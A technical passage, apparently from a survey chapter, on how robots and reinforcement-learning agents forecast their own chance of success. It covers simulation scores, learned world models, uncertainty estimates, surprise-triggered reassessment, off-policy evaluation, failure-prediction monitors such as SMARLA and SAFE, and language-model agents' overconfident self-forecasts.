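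Verbal labels can hide how often a policy fails. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) used 100 simulations per task and translated the scores into five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". A score of 0.5 is labelled "good", even for a gamble that fails nine times in ten. For tasks with a clear pass or fail, reporting the share of simulated runs that pass is better. Israelsen and colleagues offer a variant of the score for such tasks, which divides the probability of passing by the probability of failing.

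In their own simulations, the score was higher when the task was easier. They gave the truck the best possible policy for its model and ran it 10,000 times on a typical map. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the score was negative. The next test used three maps, with 1,000 runs on each. The score indicated no chance of success where capture was unavoidable, was somewhat higher on a map with few routes, and was much higher on a map with several ways to escape.

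The unfinished policy described in the first section scored −1 on the same easy map. The framework also scores the solver to catch such cases.

### Checking the planner

The solver score compares the policy's simulated returns with those of a trusted planner that uses more computing power. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, 0 that the policy does much worse, and 2 that it does much better. To avoid running the trusted planner on every new map, Israelsen and colleagues ran it on 341 random delivery problems and trained neural networks to predict the average and spread of its returns on others.

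On the map with 45 intersections from the first section, a planner that looked only one move ahead surprisingly scored higher than planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. It scored 0.83, compared with 1 for the trusted planner. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners searched far enough to make the truck hesitate, which reduced its reward.

The trusted planner is not always better. It searched eight moves ahead, but a planner searching three moves ahead slightly outperformed it when the truck's moves went as intended only 25% of the time. The score also summarizes each set of returns by its average and spread, although the truck's returns tend to form two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures.

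### Learning the model from data

Many reinforcement-learning policies come without a model of their task. One remedy is to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained such models on episodes of random actions, so that one model could work for many tasks and policies.

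A forecast begins with one real observation, the starting state. The policy chooses an action, the model draws a possible next state at random from its predictions, and these two steps repeat until the episode ends. After 100 simulated episodes, the share that succeed is the forecast probability of success. The same episodes can be used to estimate the probability of other events. In one case, the forecast was an 83% chance that a robot arm would push a ball to its target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second.

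The preferred model was a recurrent variational autoencoder. "Recurrent" means that it keeps a memory of earlier steps, and the autoencoder uses random hidden variables to represent chance, so its predictions can take almost any shape. Acharya and colleagues compared it with a network that predicts a bell curve at each step and has no memory, and with a recurrent network that makes a single prediction without any randomness. They tested all three on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Pusher, where a two-jointed arm pushes a ball. The table gives Brier scores over 1,000 forecasts, where lower is better:

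| Simulated task | Autoencoder | Bell curve | Single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, arm strength hidden | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

A forecaster who always said "50%" would score 0.25, and two of the three models did worse than that on noisy CartPole. The autoencoder did better than 0.25 in every test, and its probabilities for Pusher also came closest to the observed frequencies. But 0.25 is easy to beat, since the forecaster in the first section who gave every run the same risk scored 0.09.

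In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied outcome assessment to a simulated surveillance drone with a learned world model. They report that the scores reflected changes in the drone's ability to complete its mission. They used the learned model for planning but wrote the reward functions by hand, so that they could set new tasks without retraining the model.

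### Separating chance from lack of knowledge

The 2022 autoencoder represented only aleatoric uncertainty, the chance in the task itself. It had no way to show that it had seen too little data. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, addressed this with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same job. They measured the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy, which is zero bits for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss:

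epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the pooled forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts.

Suppose one model forecasts a 100% chance that the truck will arrive and another forecasts a 100% chance that the gang will catch it. Each forecast has zero entropy, but pooling them gives a 50% chance of arrival and an entropy of one bit. All of that uncertainty is epistemic, because more data could show which model is right. If both models instead forecast a 50% chance of arrival, the pooled forecast is the same, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

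They tried this on Pusher under three conditions:

| Condition | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noisy actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The models' epistemic uncertainty was highest in unfamiliar states, yet they forecast a higher chance of success there than in the noisy condition. Acharya and colleagues report no observed success rates, so the 84.3% forecast can't be checked. A dispatcher who saw only the forecasts would prefer the unfamiliar task to the noisy one, without knowing that its forecast had less basis. The ensemble also separated epistemic uncertainty from chance imperfectly, attributing 0.129 bits to chance in the standard version of the task, which contained no randomness.

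A poorly trained model makes errors that look like noise, and a generative model may learn these errors as if they were chance, so that the same uncertainty is counted twice. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent this in two stages. They first trained an ensemble to forecast whole episodes. They then repeatedly picked one member at random, subtracted its forecast from what happened, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. A final forecast adds a random draw from this autoencoder to an ensemble member's forecast.

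With ample data on a noisy version of Pusher, the new method had a Brier score of 0.072, compared with 0.391 for the 2022 autoencoder design. With a tenth of the data, the scores were 0.061 and 0.439. On a simulated drone carrying a load of unknown mass, the new method scored 0.190 with ample data and 0.245 with scarce data. The latter is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of success.

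The older design scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher in 2022, but a worse 0.391 on a version of the task with a time limit and a different experimental setup. A forecaster that does well on one version of a task may do badly on another, so it needs to be tested on each.

### Reassessing when predictions fail

A forecast made before departure goes out of date if a road closes during the run. Repeating the full set of simulations at every step may take too much computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes a test that takes little computing and decides when a new forecast is worth computing.

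At each step, the software compares the latest observation with the prediction for that step from its original simulations. It does this using the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the index falls below a threshold, the software runs new simulations from the current state and updates the forecast.

Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that a robot will see no craters at a certain step, 20% that it will see one, 7% two and 3% three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 7% + 3% = 10%. If it sees two, the index is 3%, which is below a threshold of 5% and triggers a new forecast. Even with a perfect model, the robot would see two or three craters 10% of the time and make a new forecast, but a needless reassessment uses only computing time.

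Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Hitting too many craters broke the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot chose its destination in one of three ways: at random, by a single forecast at the start, or by a forecast updated whenever the surprise index fell below 0.05. It made 100 attempts with each way of choosing in each environment. When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of forecast led to more deliveries than random choice, and updating made no difference. When the obstacles moved at step 10 but the robot's map stayed the same, updating led to significantly more deliveries than random choice or a single forecast.

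In a second experiment, the researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. The forecasts fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier. A supervisor can use such forecasts to decide when to give a robot more freedom, as well as when to take over.

These conditions favoured the method because the robot's model matched the simulator except for the out-of-date obstacle map, and the test monitored the number of craters and dust zones in view, where that error would appear. A fault that left those counts unchanged would not trigger a new forecast. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) later tested the method on live robots as well as in simulation, and studied how the threshold affected its accuracy and the amount of computation it needed. The paper presents the surprise index as a measure of model quality,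 which fills one of the three gaps in the original framework.

The index can also be low when the model is correct. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a rare event that the model allows for is generally difficult to distinguish from an anomaly that it cannot explain. One unexpected reading justifies a new forecast, but only a series of them can show that the model itself is wrong.

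Assumption-alignment tracking, Cao and colleagues' method from the first section, checks the robot's assumptions instead. The designer lists them in advance, for example that the road is passable and the position sensor is accurate, and a small program checks each one during the task. The checks can identify the cause of a problem, whereas a low surprise index shows only that something unexpected has happened.

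Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot relies on a huge number of assumptions. Checking them all could take more computation than making the robot's decisions, and a designer can't know in advance which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also change the chance of success without making success impossible. The surprise index doesn't require listing every assumption, but the designer still has to choose which quantities to monitor.

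### Using another policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, without needing a model of the environment. It gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. This is importance sampling again, applied to actions instead of starting conditions.

Suppose the old truck took the shortcut on 20% of runs and the new one would take it on 80%. The logs cover 1,000 of the old truck's runs, including 200 shortcuts, and the gang stole the load on 20 of those and on none of the others. Each shortcut run gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the new truck's estimated theft rate is 20 × 4/1,000 = 8%, compared with 2% for the old truck.

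When an episode has many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the same probability for the old policy. The environment's probabilities, such as those for how the gang moves, are the same under both policies and cancel out. The estimated average return is the sum of each episode's weight times its return, divided by the number of episodes.

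The method is right on average over many sets of logs, but the dispatcher has only one set, and multiplying the ratios can make the estimate from it much too low or too high. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes a particular action, an episode that matches the new policy throughout has a ratio of 2 at each step and a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Only about one logged episode in a million matches, and all the others have a weight of zero. With 10,000 logged episodes, there is a 99% chance that none match, in which case the estimated return is zero. If one does match and has a return of 400, the estimate is about 42,000.

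Smaller differences between policies cause the same problem in longer episodes. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Then 10,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 4,600 episodes of the new policy if each episode has 20 steps, but only about as informative as four if each has 200 steps.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes keeps the estimate within the range of observed returns. In the example with one match, this gives 400 instead of 42,000, but the estimate still relies on a single episode. Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step prevents later choices from distorting earlier rewards. Another method starts from a model's forecast and uses the reweighted logs only to correct its errors, much as paired real tests corrected a simulator in the previous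 section. This estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded action probabilities are right, and it varies less when the model is good. Other methods give a lower bound on the new policy's return instead of a single estimate.

None of these refinements can make up for missing data. If the old policy never took the shortcut, its logs contain no evidence about it. The method also requires knowing how likely the old policy was to choose each action it took. Logs from human drivers don't include these probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate them, and the estimates will be wrong if the drivers acted on information missing from the logs.

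### When the model is wrong

Errors in a model carry over to the forecasts made from it. Suppose the gang has started to ambush trucks on 5% of mornings and always succeeds, but the truck's model doesn't include ambushes. The truck might complete 10,000 simulated runs without a theft. By the formula in the previous section, the theft rate would then be below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only in the model. More simulated runs would lower this bound without correcting for the missing ambushes.

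Israelsen and colleagues recognize this problem. The data behind their scores come largely from the software's own version of the task, and their framework can detect only what its designers built it to detect. A partial safeguard is to trust the outcome score only when the solver and model scores are also good. Logs are less affected because they record real events, including ambushes, but they help only if the old policy drove through places where ambushes happen and the gang has not changed its habits since.

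High epistemic uncertainty can indicate that a forecast is based on little data, and a later section examines disagreement within an ensemble as a warning sign. But if all the models learned from logs without ambushes, they may all produce the same wrong forecast. The surprise index can reveal the error once the gang appears in an unexpected place, which may be too late to protect that load of doughnuts but still in time to help with the next.

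The most direct way to check a forecaster is to compare its forecasts with real outcomes. This still takes real runs, but each run can test the forecaster under different conditions. A dispatcher could run the policy once in each of 1,000 combinations of map, weather and load. One run is far too few to measure the failure rate for any one combination, but together the runs can show whether the forecasts are calibrated. If they are, the dispatcher has some reason to trust a forecast for a new combination that resembles those tested.

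## Learning to predict success from past outcomes

We can use past runs to train a forecaster as well as to check one. Suppose the dispatcher has records of 1,000 deliveries, each with the map, weather, load and result. A second model can learn from these records to estimate the chance of success on the next delivery, without simulating the truck or the gang. Uesato and colleagues trained a risk predictor this way, although they used it to find crashes, not to decide whether the agent should act.

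The inputs to such a predictor can describe the task, the current state or the policy's internal signals. The label is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. If training uses the Brier score as its penalty, predicting the true probability of success minimizes the average penalty. For runs that succeed 20% of the time, predicting 0.2 gives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 and 0.20 for predicting 0.

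### Passing outcomes back through an episode

An episode has many steps but only one outcome, and a predictor used during a run needs a training target for each step. A standard method in reinforcement learning is to build each step's target from the predictor's own estimate for the next step.

Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, used this method for robots that practise without anyone returning them to the start. Their agent alternates between doing the task and going back, and it should not waste time practising where it is already good. They define competence as γᵗ, where t is the number of steps the policy takes to reach its goal and γ is a discount factor. A network called the success critic learns to estimate this quantity. Let f(s′) be 1 if the next state s′ matches the goal and 0 otherwise. The critic's target is the average of

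f(s′) + (1 − f(s′)) × γ × Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the current policy's action in s′ and Q is a slowly updated copy of the critic. A step that reaches the goal has a target of 1, the step before it γ, and the one before that γ². With γ = 0.99, a state 70 steps from the goal gets about 0.50.

Patil and colleagues warn that this score is not a probability. A policy that always arrives in 70 steps scores 0.50, and so does one that arrives on the next step half the time and never arrives otherwise. Setting γ to 1 and the target to zero when time runs out would make the critic estimate the probability of arriving in time, provided its inputs include the time remaining.

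The higher the critic's score, the more likely the agent is to switch between practising the task and returning to the start. On a benchmark of four simulated robot tasks, the agent learned faster and performed better overall than earlier methods that work without resets. Performance fell only modestly without the early switching, so these results are weak evidence that the critic's scores were accurate.

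Failures can spread backwards in the same way. *CMP* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Competence Manifold Projection, a method for a four-legged robot whose arm must follow a commanded path. Competence here means not falling, whether or not the arm reaches its target. An encoder compresses each command into a six-number code, z. A safety estimator, W(s, z), then predicts the robot's highest achievable probability of staying safe forever from state s if it follows z now and the best possible codes afterwards.

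The training targets start at the end of a recorded run and work backwards:

- 0 if the robot has failed;
- 1 if the run has reached its time limit;
- otherwise, 0.2 × W(next state, 0) + 0.8 × (target for the next step).

W(next state, 0) is the estimator's current output for a code of all zeros, which training makes one of the safest codes. Suppose this output is 0.9 for every state and the robot falls. The target is 0 at the fall, 0.18 one step earlier, 0.32 two steps earlier and 0.80 ten steps earlier. These targets lower the estimates near the fall, so later rounds of training also lower the estimates for steps further back.

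The estimate is conservative because the robot may fall if it is too high, whereas an estimate that is too low makes the robot needlessly cautious. Using the all-zero code and the recorded commands can lower the estimate, since better codes and commands may exist. Cheng and colleagues prove that the target is therefore a lower bound on the true probability, but the proof assumes that the estimates inside the target are correct. The time limit can raise the estimate, since a robot still standing at the end gets a 1 even if it is about to fall.

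To check the estimator, five people judged whether the robot could still be saved in each of 500 states. They thought it could be saved in 2% of the states with scores below 0.6, 39% of those between 0.6 and 0.8, and 98% of those above 0.8. About a quarter of the states fell in the middle range, where, by their judgement, the supposed lower bound was too optimistic. An alarm for every score below 0.8 would have gone off in 96% of the states where they thought the robot was beyond saving, and in 14% of the others.

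The robot doesn't need the estimator during operation. Training arranges the codes so that riskier commands lie further from zero, and the robot shrinks any code beyond a chosen radius. In simulated tests with targets behind the robot, which training did not cover, 46.9% of runs survived, compared with 4.7% for an earlier controller. The arm missed its target by 79 cm on average, so the robot often stayed upright by giving up much of the task. A simple rule that clipped commands did better on these targets (90.2%) but worse on paths in reverse order (33.0%, compared with 65.2%). On hardware, the robot survived 42 of 45 trials with the learned codes, compared with 12 for the earlier controller. Cheng and colleagues attribute one of the three failures to the estimator overestimating safety.

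### Warning signs inside the policy

A predictor can also use signals that the policy already computes. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors policies that choose actions by their Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow each available action. The monitor needs only these values, whether the policy works from camera images or sensor readings.

The method first groups similar states by dividing each Q-value by a width d and rounding up. With d = 100, a truck whose three roads have Q-values of 380, 310 and 150 is in the same abstract state as one whose roads have 395, 305 and 120, because both give 4, 4 and 2. In a simulated highway task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 abstract ones.

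The monitor records which abstract states have occurred so far in an episode. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converts this record into a probability of a safety violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval, calculated from the spread among the trees, reaches 50%. Waiting for the average itself to reach 50% would produce fewer false alarms but later warnings. These are the results for 1,000 test episodes per task:

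| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 4 | 3 |

The monitor's perfect record on Cart-Pole is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing up to 3% of violations. On the highway, it missed a third of the collisions. About half of its alarms were false, and some of the correct ones came only one step before the crash. Counting how often each abstract state occurred made predictions more accurate late in an episode but raised false alarms to 67. The test episodes came from the same simulated tasks as the training episodes, so they don't show how well the monitor would work in new conditions.

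*SAFE* (2025) tests a monitor on tasks missing from its training data. The policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mainly from demonstrations, but the monitor would need only hidden states and recorded outcomes from a reinforcement-learning policy too. At each step, it takes the numbers in the model's last layer, e, and a small network g converts them into a value between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total:

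score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones, so it needs one label per run and no record of when things went wrong. A second version uses a network with memory in place of the running total.

The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The method uses past successful runs to set a limit for each time step, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 10%, will ever cross it. This guarantee requires new runs to be statistically similar to the runs used to set the limits, and runs on new tasks may not be.

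In one simulated benchmark, the researchers trained the monitor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, repeating this with different random splits. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the monitor's two versions averaged 81–82% on familiar tasks and 77–78% on unseen ones, where results ranged from 71% to 85%. The hidden states therefore contain signs of failure that carry over between tasks. A later section compares the monitor with other methods.

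### Predicting success before the start

Before a run, the task description is the only information available about that run. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to play Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and 80% of the goals are impossible, such as growing a lion where there is no water.

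A separately trained version of the language model processes the goal, and a small network converts the resulting internal representation into a probability of success. Both learn from the outcomes of recent episodes. Similar goals have similar representations, so practice on one goal also updates the predictions for similar ones. The agent uses these predictions to choose what to practise, favouring goals whose predicted success has recently changed the most.

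Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four alternatives. Two regularly stop training to test the agent, either on every goal or on samples from expert-defined groups of goals. The other two use only training results, tracked either for each goal or for each expert-defined group. With 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN's predictions were about as accurate as those of the methods that use extra tests or expert-defined groups. MAGELLAN needed no extra test episodes, while testing by group took 2,048 per group after every 1,000 training episodes. The comparison used group averages, which can hide errors on individual goals.

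The next table gives the average gap between predicted and observed success rates on goals missing from training:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Record for each expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

A method that keeps a separate record for each goal predicts zero success for any goal it has not seen. This prediction was correct for carnivores only because the agent trained with that method never learned to grow them. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN trained an agent that reached 90% success on all four types of goal, although the agent with expert groups learned faster.

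Larger language models can forecast their own success when asked, without special training. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 how likely they were to complete each of 100 software repairs. Before starting a repair, the models could inspect the code but not run or change it. They completed 35%, 22% and 27% of the repairs, respectively, but Gemini's average forecast was 99%. The forecasts were also poor at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. Newer models have since replaced these three models.

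Seeing the finished repair did not improve the forecasts. The AUROCs fell slightly, to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, though with 100 tasks the drop could be due to chance. The average forecasts were 73%, 77% and 61%. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure of such miscalibration, groups forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed success rate in each band. After the repair, the ECE was 0.42 for GPT and 0.37 for Claude. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced these to 0.30 and 0.24.

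For GPT, a simple statistical rescaling of the forecasts reduced the ECE to 0.01, but rescaling can't improve how the forecasts rank jobs, so it doesn't help anyone decide which jobs to withhold.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models were overconfident before attempting a task. But their decisions about whether to attempt tasks where failure was costly were roughly rational given their stated confidence, so better forecasts would have led to better decisions. By contrast, the models that Pathak and Krishna tested barely responded to the price of asking for help.

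Training on outcomes improves these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to state, at every step of the household text game ALFWorld, its chance of completing the episode. The reward for a stated chance was one minus its Brier score. The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four variants of the reward, and task success did not drop.

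Much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, and average confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%. The ranking also improved, with the AUROC on the first three steps rising from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful episodes rose from 49% to 56–66%.

### Learning from a supervisor's decisions

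When a person intervenes before the policy succeeds or fails, no record shows whether it would have succeeded, but the intervention itself can serve as a label. Competence-aware systems, which Connor Basich and colleagues introduced in 2020, learn from human feedback how much autonomy to use in each situation. They have four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: a person performs the action, the system asks for approval before acting, the system acts while a person watches and can override it, and the system acts alone.

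The system estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override each action in each situation. It then plans both the action and the level of autonomy, accounting for the demands on the person's time. Suppose asking for approval carries a penalty of 3, an override carries a penalty of 20, and uneventful supervision carries none. The truck should ask whenever the chance of an override is above 3/20, or 15%. If the dispatcher has overridden 2 of 40 turns at a quiet junction, the estimated chance is 5%, so the truck can turn there under supervision without asking first.

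Basich and colleagues define the system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy that would be best if the system knew the supervisor's feedback probabilities exactly. Competence therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the policy. An overcautious dispatcher can give a capable truck too little autonomy, and an inattentive one can give a poor truck too much. Feedback also looks random if the supervisor reacts to something that the system doesn't represent, such as children near the road.

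### When failures are too rare to learn from

For each task, SMARLA's training data included between 215 and 279 episodes with violations, or 6–13% of the total. The simulated humanoid in the section on testing failed in one of every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting 200 failures would take 22 million episodes. Passing a fall back to the earlier steps of its episode produces many training targets, but they all come from the same fall and add little information about other ways to fall.

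One remedy is to learn from weaker versions of the policy, as Uesato and colleagues did. Another is to collect extra failures on purpose. For its tests on a real arm, *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each task. A predictor trained on such a balanced set overstates the risk where failures are rarer, but the evaluator can correct this:

corrected odds of failure = predicted odds × (real odds ÷ odds in the training data).

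Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance of failure, which is odds of 9 to 1. If half the training runs failed but only 1% of real runs do, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. This assumes the collected failures resemble those in normal use.

False alarms are harder to correct. If one highway episode in 1,000 ended in a collision, a monitor with SMARLA's error rates on that task would raise about 70 false alarms for every collision it correctly predicted. The detectors in the next section learn from successful runs alone, so they need failures only for testing.

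### When the policy changes

A predictor trained on one policy's outcomes may be wrong about the next version. If an update enables the truck to handle fog, a predictor trained on the old policy's outcomes will still predict failure in fog, so a person will keep driving in those conditions. Since the truck then never drives itself in fog, there will be no new outcomes to correct the predictor.

The success critic avoids much of this lag because it trains on the same batches of experience as the policy, and each target uses the current policy's next action. MAGELLAN uses only recent outcomes, but a long window can still lag. If success on a goal jumps from 20% to 80%, a window of the last 100 attempts still averages 50% after 50 new ones. A shorter window responds faster but gives noisier estimates.

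Updating a policy can also change what the internal signals used by a monitor mean. Hathidara observed this with token entropy, a measure of how widely a language model spreads its probability over possible next words. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did in all three test environments. After training on recorded episodes, entropy had fallen about sixfold, and its AUROC in two of the environments was 0.40 and 0.43, worse than chance. Both tests used episodes from the untrained model, so the difference came from the signal, not the episodes. Evaluators should therefore retest monitors such as SMARLA or SAFE after every policy update.

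### Hard tasks or a weak policy

A predictor can also score well by learning only which tasks are hard. Suppose the truck succeeds on 90% of runs on one map and 10% on another, with equally many runs on each. A predictor that always outputs the map's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones on the same map. Its predictions are enough to decide where to send the truck, but they can't show whether to stop a particular run halfway.

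The predictor also may not transfer to another truck. If only one of two trucks has radar and drives well in fog, a predictor trained on their pooled records will be wrong about both in fog. The evaluator can detect this by comparing the predictor's forecasts on tasks where the two policies perform differently. Training on a single policy's outcomes, as MAGELLAN does, removes this confusion but not every error. Gaven and colleagues attribute MAGELLAN's errors on unseen goals to the agent's imperfect generalization, since skill at growing one carnivore did not always carry over to another.

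Hathidara separated task difficulty from the progress of an attempt by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the AUROC for these comparisons was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain. Few tasks had both outcomes, so the comparisons could have missed a small improvement. Training helped the agent recognize difficult tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the game, the AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70.

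A predictor can also score well just by tracking elapsed time, because failed attempts tend to last longer. In Hathidara's recorded episodes, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had AUROCs of 0.79–0.86. It did at least as well as the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments. SAFE's running total should be compared with the same kind of baseline, since it also grows with time.

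In a second text game, TextWorld, training did improve comparisons between attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over whole episodes.

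## Uncertainty and novelty as signs of incompetence

A monitor that learns from past outcomes needs recorded failures, and a good policy produces few. Many researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that require none. They reason that if a policy is uncertain, or its input is unfamiliar, it will probably fail. The argument has two premises:

- A high uncertainty or novelty score means that the policy has little experience of the situation.
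- A policy with little experience of a situation will probably fail in it, and a policy with plenty will probably succeed.

Both are often true, but there are well-documented exceptions to each.

### Entropy, disagreement and distillation

Many policies give each action a probability, π(a|s), and then draw one at random. The entropy of these probabilities measures how widely the policy spreads its choice:

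entropy = −Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s).

The doughnut truck has five actions. If it goes straight with probability 96% and takes each of the other four with probability 1%, its entropy is 0.32 bits. If all five are equally likely, its entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum.

Entropy costs almost nothing to compute, but it comes from a single network, which may be confidently wrong in a situation it has never met. An ensemble offers a partial check. Researchers train several policies on the same task, changing only the random numbers from which each network starts. Where experience was plentiful, the policies should end up choosing alike. Elsewhere, their choices depend more on those starting numbers. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up how far each policy's probabilities πᵢ lie from the ensemble's average π̄:

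disagreement = Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a|s) log₂ [πᵢ(a|s) / π̄(a|s)].

If two trucks each choose a road with probability one, their disagreement is zero when the roads are the same and two bits when they differ. This disagreement equals the epistemic uncertainty from the section on forecasting, multiplied by the number of policies. Rotman and colleagues also train several estimators of a state's value and add up the distances of their estimates from the average.

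Random network distillation looks at the input instead of the policy's choice. It uses two networks. One, g, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary. The other, f, learns to copy those outputs on familiar inputs. Its copying error is the novelty score:

novelty(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖².

Because g follows no rule that f could learn, f matches g well only on inputs similar to those it was trained on. Researchers first used the difference between the outputs of f and g to reward agents for exploring new states.

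### Does a high score mean little experience?

A policy can spread its choices over several actions simply because they are equally good. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, showed this with an ensemble of agents on a 10-by-10 grid. The agents could move only up, down, left or right, so two moves were equally good wherever the goal lay diagonally ahead. The agents disagreed along these diagonals, although nothing there was unfamiliar or dangerous. Equally good actions can also raise entropy. A truck with two equally safe roads may take each half the time, which gives an entropy of one bit.

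Eilers and colleagues measured the disagreement twice, once with an unfamiliar obstacle on the grid and once with a familiar obstacle in its place, and used the difference as their signal. Disagreement between equally good moves appears in both measurements and cancels out. Without a monitor, the agents had a 4.2% chance of hitting the unfamiliar obstacle. If they avoided it whenever an alarm sounded, this chance would fall to 0.39% with alarms based on disagreement alone and to 0.25% with alarms based on the difference. Both had false-alarm rates of about 11%. However, swapping the obstacle requires knowing which object is unfamiliar, and a system that knew this would have little need for the alarm.

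A different weakness of novelty scores is that the designer decides how different an input must be to count as novel. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained a policy on Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball to break bricks. They trained it with a black background and tested it with various shades of grey. Ordinary distillation detected only the most severe changes. They then passed the random network's output through the function sin(βx). A larger β makes this output change faster from one input to the next, so the copy is accurate only very close to the training inputs. With a well-chosen β, the monitor would have switched the policy off by step 50 on a background of shade 15, where black is 0 and white is normally 255.

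A person would see Breakout with a nearly black background as the same game. The policy may have played it just as well, but Selby and Staley report no game scores. They define unfamiliar states as unsafe, which assumes the link between novelty and failure without testing it.

### Four cases

Testing that link requires counting successes and failures under both familiar and novel conditions. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. They then ran 100 episodes under the training conditions and 100 under each of five new conditions. Added together, the results are:

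| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 99 | 1 |
| Novel conditions | 285 | 215 |

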